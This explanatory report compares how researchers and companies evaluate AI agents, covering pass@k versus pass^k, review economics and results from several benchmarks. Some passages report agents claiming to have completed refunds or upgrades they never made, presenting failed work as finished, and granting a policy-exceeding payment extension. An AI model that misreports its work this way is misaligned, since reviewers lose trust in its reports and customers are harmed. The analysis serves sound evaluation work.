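| Source of tasks | A fixed set, often based on completed work such as resolved software issues | Users' requests, sometimes with a private set based on logs and support tickets |
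| Runs | Often one per task, sometimes several from the same starting state | Usually one per live request, with no controlled repetition |
| Grader | A program or an LLM judge | Experts and users, often with help from rules or an LLM judge |
| Timing | Before deployment | During development and in use |
| Measure | Average success rate, usually pass@1 | Quality of output, user feedback and time saved |
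| What is published | The method and scores, and often the tasks | Little, apart from selected results and anonymous survey answers |

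## Why do they care about different properties?

Academic studies tend to focus on feasibility and companies on reliability for several reasons, some of which explain more than others. Studies and products have different purposes, failures harm a company far more than a researcher, repeated runs are expensive, and researchers and companies have different reasons to publish.

### What the test is for

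A researcher who asks whether a new model can repair a certain kind of software bug has an answer once it has repaired a few, but a hotel company choosing a support agent needs to know how reliably it will handle guests' requests. *AI Agents That Matter* (Kapoor, Stroebl et al., 2024) similarly distinguishes model evaluation from downstream evaluation. Researchers and model developers use model evaluation to learn which changes to the training data or design improve accuracy, while people who build products use downstream evaluation to decide which model or agent to use.

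The purpose of an evaluation affects even basic choices, such as whether to report what an agent costs to run. Prices tend to fall over time, and large providers can charge less than small ones, so a researcher comparing model designs has good reason to leave prices out. A company has to pay those prices, so it needs to know what they are and when they change.

Kapoor and colleagues illustrated this with NovelQA, a benchmark that gives a model a whole novel and asks all the questions about it at once. This tests efficiently whether models can handle long texts, but readers using a real product would ask their questions one at a time, and the model would have to process the novel again for each one. Retrieving only the relevant passages was about equally accurate. It cost half as much as the whole-novel approach on the benchmark but less than a twentieth as much when the questions came separately,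 so a developer who relied on the benchmark would have underestimated the cost advantage tenfold.

The same paper gives an example more directly related to reliability. In 2024 an agent called STeP led the leaderboard of WebArena, a set of 812 tasks on copies of websites, with a success rate of 35.8%. Its developers had written fixed procedures for tasks they knew were in the benchmark, such as finding a user's profile by adding a standard ending to the site's address. Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that this was a sensible way to complete a known set of tasks, but the procedure would fail as soon as a site changed its addresses. The score was therefore reasonable evidence of feasibility on those sites, but poor evidence of how the agent would perform over a year of use.

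*More than Marketing?* (2024), an interview study of people who use AI benchmarks in their work, found that a low score could stop a deployment but a high score didn't guarantee one. This makes sense if benchmarks mainly measure feasibility, which is necessary for reliability but not sufficient.

Purpose explains much of why people care about different properties, but it doesn't separate universities from companies. Companies develop most leading models, and their research teams ask the same scientific questions as academics. The people who choose an agent for a product may work at the same company as those researchers.

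### What a failure costs

Suppose a completed request is worth $10 to the hotel company, and an unnoticed failure costs it $200 in compensation and lost business. An agent that succeeds 95% of the time brings in an average of $9.50 per request (0.95 × $10), but its failures cost an average of $10 per request (0.05 × $200), so the company loses an average of $0.50 per request.

Now suppose an employee checks each result for $1 and catches every failure. A caught failure earns nothing, but it no longer costs $200. With the same agent, the company now makes an average of $8.50 per request, which is $9.50 in revenue minus $1 for the check. To earn that much without review, the company would need an agent that fails about 0.7% of the time instead of 5%.

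The table shows the average profit or loss per request at other success rates, leaving out the cost of running the agent.

| Success rate | No review | $1 review that catches every failure | $1 review that catches half of failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | −$95.00 | $4.00 | −$46.00 |
| 80% | −$32.00 | $7.00 | −$13.00 |
| 95% | −$0.50 | $8.50 | $3.50 |
| 99% | $7.90 | $8.90 | $7.90 |
| 99.9% | $9.79 | $8.99 | $8.89 |

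With perfect review, the company makes money even if the agent fails half the time. Without review, the agent must succeed about 95.2% of the time for the company to break even. At a success rate of 99.9%, reviewing every result costs more than it saves. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) gives a general rule that review is worthwhile when the probability of a correct result is below 1 − r − c/L, where r is the probability that a result is still wrong after review, c is the cost of the review, and L is the loss from an error. For the hotel company with a perfect reviewer, the threshold is 1 − 0 − 1/200, or 99.5%.

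Programmers took up AI assistants early partly because checking the output takes little effort. Rabanser and colleagues point out that coding assistants became widespread despite imperfect reliability because a person reviews the code before it takes effect. Benchmarks usually leave out this human review, so they can underestimate how useful an agent is. Kapoor and colleagues cite an experiment in which simple human feedback raised GPT-4's success on a set of hard programming problems from 0% to over 86%.

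*The Checking Problem* (2026) argues that in regulated firms the cost of checking can limit deployment more than the frequency of errors does. An employee can quickly compare a date an agent copied from a form with the original, but an expert may have to work through a whole case again to check a decision that depends on judgement. If review cost the hotel company $9.50 per request, it would use up everything the 95% agent earned.

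Reviewers also miss errors. Banerjee's *How to Evaluate Production AI Agents*, an article from the software company Salesforce, describes an agent that tells a customer it has processed a refund without using the refund tool, much like the agent that confirmed the quiet room without changing the booking. An employee who reads only the conversation will approve the result. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) describes research in which people engaged more with checking when it took less effort or when the consequences of an error were more obvious. An employee who sees 19 correct results for every wrong one may therefore stop looking closely. The last column of the table may then be more realistic than the one before it.

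Companies may also be tempted to skip the check. The economic model in *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) predicts that automation will keep getting cheaper while verification stays expensive, especially for long tasks that need experts, and that this will push firms to deploy agents without verifying their work. The cost of failure gives a company a reason to care about reliability only if the company pays it. In the hotel example, if guests bear the $200 loss and never complain, the company's accounts show a profit of $9.50 per request without review and $8.50 with it.

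The calculation uses only the average success rate, which is pass@1. Without review, two agents that each succeed 95% of the time lose the company the same $0.50 per request, whether their failures always occur on the same tasks or occur at random. So the cost of failure explains why companies care about failure rates, but it doesn't fully explain why they care about consistency. Consistency also matters because a company can keep an agent away from tasks it always fails. Another reason, which Mohammadi and colleagues emphasize, is that auditing and compliance rules can require behavior that a company can repeat and explain.

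### What repetition costs

To measure consistency, an evaluator has to run each task several times. A test with 500 tasks and 20 runs of each needs 10,000 runs. *ShellBench* (2026), a benchmark of 100 everyday tasks, provides estimated prices per run for current models, averaged over several harnesses. At those prices, the test would cost:

| Model | Price per run | 500 tasks, one run each | 500 tasks, 20 runs each |
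|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | $1.10 | $550 | $11,000 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | $0.83 | $415 | $8,300 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $0.32 | $160 | $3,200 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | $0.13 | $65 | $1,300 |

GPT-6 Astra's runs cost between $0.60 and $1.94 each, depending on which harness the evaluator used, so 10,000 runs could cost from $6,000 to $19,400. Paying people to write tasks or check grades would cost extra.

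Longer tasks are far more expensive. In *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench 2.0* (2026), GPT-6 Astra cost about $397 per task, or $30,581 for one pass through the benchmark. Twenty passes would cost roughly $612,000. Much of that would go to unsolved tasks, which cost $664 on average, compared with $101 for solved ones.

High prices have discouraged researchers from repeating evaluations for some time. In 2024, Kapoor and colleagues calculated that running an agent once on SWE-bench, a benchmark of over 2,000 programming tasks, could cost more than $8,000 if every task reached the $4 limit that one research team had set. They suggested that this was why papers on agents rarely reported the uncertainty in their scores. When they repeated published evaluations of other agents five times each, many of the published scores were higher than their best result. In *OSWorld-Pro* (2026), which tests agents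 that operate a computer through its screen, the average cost per task ranges from $0.15 to $9.56 depending on the model.

But price can't be the whole explanation, because it limits the total number of runs, not how an evaluator divides them up. Running 25 tasks 20 times each costs about the same as running 500 similar tasks once. Yao and colleagues deliberately chose a smaller set of 165 carefully prepared tasks for τ-bench and ran them repeatedly. A researcher who runs 500 tasks once each learns more about the range of tasks an agent can do but less about whether it can repeat a success, so the choice depends on the study's purpose as well as its budget.

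Companies can also recover the cost of the test. At $200 per unnoticed failure, the $11,000 test costs as much as 55 failures. A hotel company with 100 requests a day and a 95% success rate would have that many in 11 days. If the test helped the company choose a better agent or showed where to add a check, it could pay for itself within weeks. A university group has no such savings and needs a grant or a donation. Rabanser and colleagues ran their repeated tests with the help of computing credits from OpenAI and Google.

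### What people publish

A research paper has to offer something new, and other researchers should be able to reproduce its results with the accompanying code and data. A fixed benchmark suits both needs because everyone attempts the same tasks and a higher score is an easily understood claim of progress. Kapoor and colleagues criticize many benchmarks but credit fair comparison on shared tests with much of the progress in machine learning over the last half century.

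They also showed that accuracy scores alone can hide large differences in cost. On OpenAI's Python problems, they tried a simple method: rerunning a model up to five times whenever its code failed the example tests, raising the temperature a little each time. This was about as accurate as the best specialized agent they tested. One published agent, LATS, cost over 50 times as much to run. The papers on these agents did not present cost as a main result, so a reader who saw only the accuracy scores would have had little reason to prefer the simple method.

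Companies have different constraints. A month of an agent's live conversations with hotel guests would be excellent evidence of its reliability, but the company can't publish the guests' names and bookings, and nobody could rerun the month with a different agent. Even when companies release benchmarks, they may replace the original material. *One Success Isn't Reliability* uses tasks written with synthetic records instead of releasing raw user logs or customer transcripts.

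Companies also have a commercial reason to choose flattering measures. When Mistral released a model in 2024, it published a chart that used active parameters, the internal values a model uses to process each piece of text, as a stand-in for cost. The chart made Mistral's earlier Mixtral 8x7B look about as cheap as Meta's Llama 2 13B, although one provider charged twice as much for Mixtral. Kapoor and colleagues presume that Mistral chose the measure because it made the company's models look good, which is a plausible guess.

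The evidence that publication pressure affects what people choose to measure is weaker than the evidence for the other causes. It consists mostly of individual cases, which can't show how often this happens. Kapoor and colleagues could not match some published scores, which suggests that companies are not the only ones who want good results.

### Where the divide breaks down

Companies have shaped how both feasibility and reliability are measured, so the difference in priorities is not simply one between academics and companies. Pass@k, which measures feasibility, became standard through OpenAI's work on Codex. Researchers at Sierra, a company that sells customer-service agents, introduced pass^k in a published benchmark because they wanted to measure whether an agent would behave consistently across millions of conversations.

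Other companies have followed. Microsoft's ThinkingBox study tested 18 models in more than 180,000 runs. Four of its 14 authors came from universities and did the work as Microsoft interns. Salesforce's CRMAgentBench also uses pass^k. Banerjee's reason, that users experience a single interaction rather than an average, fits a company's purpose well.

Banerjee adds that repeated runs reveal little when tasks are too easy, because every strong model passes nearly all of them. Salesforce therefore added harder tasks, on which the best model's score fell from 96% to 66%. Publishing low scores is less awkward for a company when someone else made the models, as with the leading models in Microsoft's study. Both benchmarks use controlled conditions, so they measure consistency in a simulated business but not how the same agents perform with real customers.

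University researchers have taken a leading role in measuring reliability. Rabanser and five colleagues, all at Princeton, recommend that organizations set minimum scores for consistency and safety before moving an agent from a pilot into full use, much as aircraft systems need certification before they enter service. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2026) came from a Princeton-led team that included researchers from Microsoft and Amazon. Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan worked on both projects and also co-wrote the 2024 critique of benchmarks that reported a single accuracy figure.

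## How far does success fall when the agent must repeat it?

In 2024, the best agent on τ-bench succeeded in about 61% of single runs on retail tasks, but its pass^8, the chance of succeeding in all eight runs of a task, was just under 25%. In newer tests, the drop ranges from less than one percentage point on short programming problems to more than 40 points on business tasks.

### τ-bench and its successors

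For τ-bench, Yao and colleagues simulated an online shop and an airline. The shop's database holds 500 customers, 50 products and 1,000 orders, and the airline's holds 500 customers, 300 flights and 2,000 reservations. The agent reads and changes these records through 15 tools in the shop and 13 at the airline. Each has a written policy that the agent must follow. The shop's policy, for example, allows a customer to return or exchange items from an order only once.

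GPT-4 plays the customer from private instructions. In one task, the customer wants to return a water bottle and exchange a pet bed and an office chair for the cheapest versions. If only the return or the exchange is possible, the customer prefers whichever saves more money, but wants to know how much each would save. The instructions also describe the customer as "in debt and sad today, but very brief". To pass, the agent must return the water bottle, make no other change to the database, and mention both $54.04 and $41.64.

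GPT-4o, the best of the 12 models, succeeded in 61.2% of retail runs and 35.2% of airline runs. Yao and colleagues set the agent's temperature to zero, so much of the difference between runs probably came from the customer's wording.

The researchers also read 36 of GPT-4o's retail failures. In about 20, the agent gave a tool the wrong details or gave the customer wrong or incomplete information. In nine it chose the wrong action under the policy, and in seven it completed only part of a request. Removing the written policy lowered the retail score by only 4.4 percentage points, so GPT-4o apparently handled most retail tasks by common sense. On the airline tasks, where the rules are less intuitive, removing the policy lowered its score from 33.2% to 10.8%.

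The benchmark has had two successors, τ²-bench and τ³-bench, which Barres, one of their developers, dates to June 2025 and March 2026. τ²-bench added telecom support tasks in which the simulated customer can use tools too. The best models now pass nearly all of those tasks, and LLM Stats' *Tau2 Telecom* page lists Claude Opus 4.6 at 99.3%. τ³-bench added banking tasks that require the agent to search a large collection of documents. It also included needed corrections to older tasks. Princeton's leaderboard page *τ-bench (airline, original)* lists known faults in 24 of the 50 airline tasks.

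The banking tasks are much harder. In a post discussing Claude Opus 4.7, Sierra put the room for improvement at about 63 percentage points, which means the best agent succeeded in about 37% of single runs. Artificial Analysis' *τ³-Banking Benchmark* ranks Qwen3.8 Max first with 51.3%, just ahead of Grok 4.6 with 50.7%.

A single-run score sets a lower limit on pass^k, because for any average, pass^k is lowest when every task has the same chance of success. An agent that succeeds in 99.3% of telecom runs must therefore have a pass^8 of at least 0.993^8, or about 94.5%. For a banking score of 51.3%, the limit is only 0.5%, so the banking scores are almost no help in estimating repeated success.

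In *SEATauBench*, Nguyen, Adila and colleagues (2026) ran three less powerful models three times on each τ²-bench task, with corrected versions of the airline and retail tasks. In English, the models succeeded in 62% of runs on average, and their pass^3 was roughly 41%, about two thirds of the single-run score. The researchers then translated the conversations, tools, policies and records into five other languages. Kimi-K2.5 still had the highest single-run score, at 61%, but its pass^3 was only 59% of that score. The equivalent ratio was 63% for Qwen3-235B, which had the lowest single-run score in English. The difference is small, and an agent can have a high ratio simply because it does only a few tasks dependably.

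### Twenty runs of 507 business tasks

ThinkingBox, which Microsoft published in August 2026 and later extended to newer models, repeats each task more often. Its 507 tasks are set in five fictional organizations: an electronics shop, a hotel company, a car insurer, a bank's internal IT desk, and a consulting firm's IT and HR desk. According to *One Success Isn't Reliability*, Microsoft's researchers based the tasks on confidential support cases and inspected every one by hand.

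The hotel tasks are among the most complicated. The agent has 38 tools and a 3,684-word policy, and must complete an average of 8.8 actions per task, about twice as many as in the shop. Every task has one correct final state, and a run fails if any record is wrong or missing, or if the agent made an extra change. Thirty tasks also include a check on the agent's reply.

Each model ran every task 20 times, for a total of 10,140 runs per model. The table shows, for six of the 18 models, how many tasks each passed in all 20 runs, in only some, or in none.

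| Model | pass@1 | pass@20 | pass^20 | Always passed | Sometimes passed | Never passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.5% | 79.1% | 47.5% | 241 | 160 | 106 |
| GPT-5.4 | 65.4% | 91.1% | 25.2% | 128 | 334 | 45 |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 61.9% | 86.8% | 16.2% | 82 | 358 | 67 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 58.3% | 71.0% | 45.6% | 231 | 129 | 147 |
| Kimi-K3 | 57.4% | 93.9% | 13.4% | 68 | 408 | 31 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 51.7% | 89.3% | 7.5% | 38 | 415 | 54 |

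The pass^20 column counts only tasks with 20 successes out of 20. The revised paper reports higher figures for most models, including 30.6% for GPT-5.4 and 17.6% for Kimi-K3, because it uses the simple estimate, which gives partial credit for a task with 19 successes.

GPT-5.4 passed 128 of the 507 tasks in all 20 runs and never passed 45 others. If it had the same 65.4% chance on every task, its pass^20 would be 0.654^20, or about 0.02%. It would then probably have passed none of the tasks every time, and it would almost certainly have passed each one at least once.

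On the remaining 334 tasks, GPT-5.4 succeeded in about 61% of its runs, so whether a customer gets one of these requests completed depends partly on luck. These tasks account for the entire drop from 65.4% to 25.2%.

GPT-6 Astra and Kimi-K3 differ by only one percentage point on single runs, but Astra passed every run on more than three times as many tasks. Kimi-K3 failed every run on only 31 tasks, compared with 147 for Astra.

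An older pair shows the same contrast. In Microsoft's first published results, Claude Opus 4.6 and Kimi-K2.6 had nearly equal pass@1 scores, 37.9% and 37.7%. Opus had a lower pass@20 (70.0% against 84.2%) but a higher pass^20 (13.8% against 3.2%). The newer pair is the safer example because the revised paper lowers Opus 4.6's pass@1 to 32.1%, so the two scores are no longer nearly equal. The researchers also caution that they had not verified Opus 4.6's settings in a separate coding test, where its answers were unusually repetitive.

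That coding test shows how much the drop depends on the tasks. Microsoft's researchers ran eight of the models five times each on HumanEval+, which adds further tests to OpenAI's 164 Python problems. GPT-5.4 succeeded in 93.9% of single runs and solved 88.4% of the problems all five times. For GPT-6 Astra, the figures were 94.8% and 94.5%. Five successes are easier to achieve than 20, so the drop isn't directly comparable with the one on ThinkingBox, but the same models can clearly be very consistent on short, self-contained problems.

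### Choosing which tasks to hand over

A company that can choose its agent's tasks should care more about how many tasks the agent always passes than about its average success rate. Suppose the 507 tasks arrive equally often. If the company gives GPT-6 Astra only the 231 tasks it always passed, the agent handles about 46% of requests and staff handle the rest. Kimi-K3, limited in the same way, would handle 13%. If the company can't choose the tasks, either agent would fail about 42% of requests.

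If an agent succeeds on a task 20 times in a row, its failure rate on that task could still be as high as 14%. To break even without review, the hotel company needs a success rate of about 95.2%, or a failure rate of no more than about 4.8%. Showing with 95% confidence that the agent meets that standard on a single task takes 62 successes in a row.

Picking the tasks after seeing the results also favors tasks on which the agent got lucky. An agent with a true success rate of 95% on a task has a 36% chance of succeeding in all 20 runs. The company should therefore run the chosen tasks again and judge the agent by the new results.

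Real customers will also bring new requests, so the company has to recognize which kinds the agent can handle. The five business areas are too broad to separate those requests from the ones it can't. GPT-5.4 did best in retail but still succeeded in only 76% of runs there, compared with 55% at the consulting firm. Claude Opus 5 succeeded in 81% of retail runs and 50% of hotel runs.

A hotel company would need narrower categories, such as room preferences, date changes and corporate refunds, with several different test requests in each. It would also need to count how often it receives each kind of request, since Microsoft's researchers do not claim that their tasks represent the usual mix of company work.

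### How the runs failed

Microsoft sorted the failed runs into four types. The percentages are averages across 11 models, and the examples come from *One Success Isn't Reliability*.

- Tool use (77.5%): the agent gets an error or an unsuccessful lookup and doesn't recover. A bank employee with read-only access to a system asked for permission to make changes. The tool refused because the employee already had access, but the agent replied that it had made the upgrade.
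- Wrong change (12.1%): the tools work, but the agent makes a change it shouldn't. An insurance customer had already received two payment extensions, the maximum allowed, and the agent granted a third.
- Incomplete resolution (7.9%): the agent leaves the customer without a proper answer. In a conversation about a late delivery, its last message was just "In the meantime?", and it marked the ticket as solved.
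- No change (2.5%): the agent looks up the records but never updates them. It told a customer the status of a complaint about a missing package, but didn't put the ticket on hold as the policy required.

A program assigned each failure to the first type that fitted, starting with tool use, so the 77.5% can include runs in which the agent also broke a rule or gave an incomplete answer. The mix of failure types also varies by business. In the revised paper, wrong changes make up 30% of failures in car insurance and 3.5% in the hotel tasks.

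The agent may not have caused some of the failures. The researchers counted technical errors, such as a failed connection to the model, as failed runs. The simulated customer, played by GPT-5.4-mini, could also make mistakes. In an automatic check of 19,390 customer messages, about 6% contained something the simulated customer had no basis for saying. The rate was 10% in conversations with GPT-5.4 but under 2% in those with Claude Opus 5.

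An invented detail doesn't necessarily change the outcome, but even rare errors from outside the agent greatly lower pass^20. If such errors spoiled 1% of runs at random, an otherwise perfect agent would have a pass@1 of 99% and a pass^20 of 82%. The simulated customers could therefore account for part of the gap between GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 5. The researchers did not measure how many failures these messages caused.

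### Is twenty out of twenty too strict?

One objection to pass^20 is that it treats a task with 19 successes like a task with none. GPT-5.4 scores 25.2% when only perfect records count and 30.6% under the simple estimate, a difference of about 27 tasks. Under that estimate, a task with 19 successes adds 0.36 of a task to the total, one with 18 adds 0.12, and one with 17 or fewer adds at most 0.04. To account for the difference, GPT-5.4 must have passed at least 45 tasks 18 or 19 times. A company whose staff check the agent's work could still benefit from using it on those tasks.

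Retries are also cheap. At the prices in *One Success Isn't Reliability*, GPT-5.4 cost about 9 cents per run, or 13 cents per success counting failed runs. If a company has a dependable automatic check and can rerun the agent until it passes, Kimi-K3 is a better choice than GPT-6 Astra, because Kimi-K3 solved 476 tasks at least once and Astra solved only 360.

The right standard depends on what happens after a failure. An agent needs a success rate of about 96.6% to have an even chance of passing a task 20 times in a row. That is close to the 95.2% the hotel company needs without review, so pass^20 is a reasonable standard there. With a $1 review that catches every failure, the company breaks even at a success rate of 10%, so requiring 20 successes out of 20 would rule out many profitable uses.

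But reviewers and retries help only if someone notices the failure. Microsoft's researchers examined 79,853 failed runs by 12 models. In 67% of them, the agent had changed at least one record, its last tool call had returned no explicit error, and its final message presented the work as finished. A company that reran the agent only after an error message or a reply that didn't present the work as finished would miss most of these failures.

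Even a failure that someone notices may be hard to retry. In 43% of the failed runs, the agent left a record or change that should not have been there. In a live system, unlike in ThinkingBox, the next attempt would start from those altered records, and the insurance customer might end up with a fourth extension. Pass@20 therefore overstates what retries could achieve in live use unless the company can undo the agent's changes.

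A reviewer who reads only the conversation would also approve the missing-package run, because the simulated customer replied, "Thanks, that solves it." One way to avoid both problems is to have the agent propose changes, which the system makes only after an employee approves them. A rejected proposal leaves the records unchanged, so the company can safely ask the agent to try again.

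## What happens when tasks are longer and conditions less tidy?

ThinkingBox and τ-bench repeat the same request with working tools and orderly records. Other researchers have made their tests more realistic by rewording requests and making tools fail, by basing tasks on what people ask agents to do, and by setting longer tasks.

### Rewording requests and breaking tools

*ReliabilityBench* (Gupta, 2026) combines repeated trials, reworded requests and tool failures in one score, R(k, ε, λ). The score is pass^k measured while the evaluator rewords each request with strength ε and makes tools fail at a rate set by λ. Rabanser and colleagues use similar disturbances but score each kind separately, so their scores don't show how an agent handles reworded requests and tool failures at the same time.

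One of the tasks is to book the cheapest flight from London to Paris on a given date for a passenger called Bob. A light rewording uses synonyms, writes the date differently or changes the order of the conditions. A stronger rewording can also add irrelevant details or a correction partway through. The correct booking is the same in every version, so a single program can grade them all by checking the final records.

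In the runs with tool faults, about 17.5% of tool calls go wrong. Some return an error, such as a time-out or a message that the agent has sent too many requests. Others return data that is incomplete, outdated or in an unexpected format, and an agent can easily overlook these faults.

Gemini 2.0 Flash's success rate was 96.9% with the original wording, 88.1% with the stronger rewording, and 84.0% with both rewording and tool faults. GPT-4o's results at each level of rewording were within two percentage points of Gemini's.

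This experiment is small, with 20 tasks, two models that were already old in 2026, and only two runs per setting. It has 1,280 runs in total, and the drop from 96.9% to 88.1% is a difference of 14 runs out of 160. Gupta describes the 96.9% as the result without tool faults, but only 80 of Gemini's runs had neither faults nor rewording, and no number of successes out of 80 gives that percentage. It matches 155 out of 160, so it probably includes runs with faults. The effect of the faults is therefore less certain than the effect of the wording.

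The comparison of fault types is weaker still, because it rests on a difference of four runs out of 80. Agents succeeded in 98.75% of runs when the only faults were time-outs and in 93.75% when tools refused excessive requests. In some failed runs, agents abandoned the task when they only needed to wait and try again, which is more informative than the difference in success rates.

The paper also states that single-run scores overestimate reliability by 20–40%, but the largest drop it reports is 13 percentage points. Any such figure depends on the fault rate the evaluator chose. A hotel company whose booking system fails once in a thousand calls should test at that rate, because a higher one would make its results too pessimistic.

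### Everyday tasks in cluttered workspaces

*ShellBench* takes the subjects of its 100 tasks from about 10.5 million anonymized requests to personal AI assistants. Software grouped similar requests, and GPT-6.1 Sol examined a sample from each of the 250 largest groups. It judged 233 of the groups coherent and wrote a typical scenario for each. Developers then invented the files, applications and exact requests. The subjects are therefore real and common, but the clutter in each task reflects the developers' idea of what a user's computer contains.

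The typical workspace is cluttered with 188 files, including emails, receipts, chat logs and saved web pages, and some of the information is out of date. In one task, the agent has to choose a restaurant for four people and write a short note that names the files behind its decision on budget and timing. A saved web page lists one bistro as open that evening, but an email confirms that it is closed for a private event.

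The agent chose the right restaurant in 522 of 531 runs of this task, but only 152 runs passed. Another 331 failed only because the note didn't name all the required files. The requirement is fair, since the user had asked for those files. But a run must meet every criterion to pass, so omitting a file name fails it just as sending four people to a closed restaurant would.

The researchers tested 12 models in five harnesses at three levels of reasoning effort, with three runs of each task. They left out one combination of model and harness, for a total of 53,100 runs. The table shows seven of the models, averaged over harnesses and effort levels. Its last column counts only runs that met every correctness criterion.

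| Model | pass@1 | pass^3 | Correct runs that failed a safety criterion |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.5% | 48.8% | 6.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 61.9% | 47.0% | 6.8% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 61.4% | 45.8% | 7.1% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 58.7% | 44.8% | 13.8% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 47.0% | 29.4% | 14.2% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 35.4% | 19.4% | 6.8% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 18.8% | 8.5% | 7.9% |

The top three models are 1.1 points apart, and their order depends on the harness. GPT-6 Astra beats Claude Fable 5.2 by 4.3 points in the Pi harness and trails it by 7.6 in Claude Code. The harnesses differ by less than three points when averaged over models.

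In *Introducing ShellBench, the benchmark for real-world tasks*, Koc (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra completed 75.1% of tasks at least once in three runs (pass@3) but only 48.8% all three times (pass^3). The 26-point gap is the share of tasks with mixed results, not the drop in success when the agent must repeat it. Requiring three successes lowers the single-run score of 62.5% by about 14 points, and accepting any one of three raises it by about 13.

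Some of the mixed results may come from the grader, as Koc acknowledges. An LLM judge, GPT-6.1 Sol, graded 90 of the 100 tasks and was also one of the models tested. When the researchers had 40 unchanged submissions judged repeatedly, six received both a pass and a fail. An agent that produced identical files three times could therefore appear inconsistent.

Agents sometimes completed the task but did something they shouldn't have. Of the 26,151 runs that met every correctness criterion, 2,589 (9.9%) failed a safety criterion. In one task, for example, the agent can use a private calendar entry to choose a time for a clinic appointment but must not reveal the entry in its reply to the clinic.

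Some safety criteria also penalize omissions, so the 9.9% isn't a rate of harm. One task requires a plan for collecting a child from school, and an answer fails whether it leaves the child waiting or never mentions the child. Of the ten most-failed safety criteria on the tasks chosen for public release, six penalize omissions in this way.

The judge also made mistakes. In a sample of its verdicts, human annotators rejected 7 of 17 safety failures and 3 of 84 safety passes. Because the judge passes about 94% of individual safety criteria, there could be about as many wrong passes as wrong failures. The total of 2,589 may therefore be roughly right even if many individual verdicts are wrong.

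### Turning real sessions into repeatable tests

*RealClawBench* (Lv, Li and colleagues, 2026) stays closer to real work by starting from individual sessions, taken from 76,155 in which employees of one organization used agents for work such as fixing code and extracting data. The agents ran in OpenClaw, an open-source harness.

For each chosen session, the researchers rebuilt the starting files and rewrote the request so that it made sense without the earlier conversation. A message like "do the same for the other folder" would become an instruction that states what to do and names the folder. The researchers then wrote a program for each task to check the result.

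After the researchers removed noise and repeated attempts, 40,713 sessions remained. Of these, 6,995 passed a quality screen, and a program could score 5,260. The final benchmark has 281 tasks.

Rebuilding tasks removes several things that make real work difficult. Tasks that need private online services, passwords or the current state of a program's windows are more likely to disappear or become simpler. Tasks that depend on taste, such as whether a page looks good, disappear altogether. In the remaining tasks, agents no longer have to work out what a vague message refers to, because the rewritten version makes it explicit. The checking programs can also miss poor code that produces the right file.

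Lv and colleagues compared the final tasks with the original sessions by type of task, number of user messages, tools available and number of tool calls. The largest difference was 0.045, on a scale from 0 (identical mixes) to 1 (no overlap). This is good evidence that the benchmark kept the original mix of work, but it can't show whether the tasks are as hard as the originals, since, for example, a vague request to fix a script and a precise one both count as code fixing.

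Claude Opus 4.7 did best of the 14 models, all available by May 2026. It succeeded in 65.8% of single runs and solved 75.1% of tasks at least once in three runs. The paper doesn't report pass^3, the share of tasks solved in all three runs, but these two figures imply that it was between 47% and 61%.

Compared with *ShellBench*, RealClawBench has more realistic origins and a more consistent grader, but it can include only work that a program can check.

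### Measuring how long a task an agent can do

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, uses the time horizon to relate success to task length. Its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives horizons for two success rates, 50% and 80%. A model with a 50% horizon of two hours has an estimated 50% chance of success on a task that takes a skilled person two hours. The agent is usually several times faster than the person.

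To estimate a horizon, METR first pays professionals to do the tasks, which are mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and averages the times of those who succeed. It then runs the agent six times on each task and fits a curve to the results. If t is the human time, h is the 50% horizon and b is how steeply success falls, the curve is:

p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

When t equals h, the probability is 50%. For an 80% chance, (t/h)^b must be 1/4, so the 80% horizon is h divided by 4^(1/b).

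Raising the success threshold from 50% to 80% greatly shortens the time horizon. According to METR results quoted in *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025), GPT-5 had a 50% horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes and an 80% horizon of 25 minutes, about five and a half times shorter. OpenAI's earlier model o3 had horizons of 1 hour 32 minutes and 20 minutes, respectively.

The hotel company needed a success rate of about 95.2% to break even without review. If we roughly extrapolate GPT-5's curve, the model would reach that rate only on tasks of about three and a half minutes, and 99% only on tasks of about half a minute. METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon because measuring one would take many more very short tasks, and a few faulty tasks could change the result.

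The curve may also be the wrong shape for short tasks. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalyzed 228 tasks and 26 models and found that tasks of 2 minutes and 30 minutes were almost equally hard for AI. GPT-5's 80% horizon falls in this range, so a small improvement in the model could lengthen it considerably. Extending the horizon from 30 minutes to 5 hours is a much bigger advance than extending it from 3 minutes to 30, although both are tenfold increases.

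*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), which introduced the 50% horizon, found that it had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, puts the 50% horizon at about five hours for Claude Opus 4.5 and about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, which came out two and a half months later.

The 12-hour estimate has a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra, who works at METR, explains that the tests contained few very long tasks, and that the human completion times for many of those were estimated rather than measured. In May 2026, METR added a warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with those tasks.

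The human times add further uncertainty. In *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) found that a systematic error in them as large as the usual difference between people would make horizons 2.3 times longer or shorter. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, so the trend is more dependable than any single model's horizon.

A 50% horizon also doesn't show whether an agent is consistent. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Its pass^6 on these tasks was therefore about one third, and its pass@6 was about two thirds.

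### Why longer tasks fail more often

Each additional step gives an agent another chance to make a mistake. If every step succeeds 98% of the time, independently of the others, a six-step task succeeds about 89% of the time and a 20-step task about 67%. Real agents can correct some mistakes, but uncorrected mistakes can cause others.

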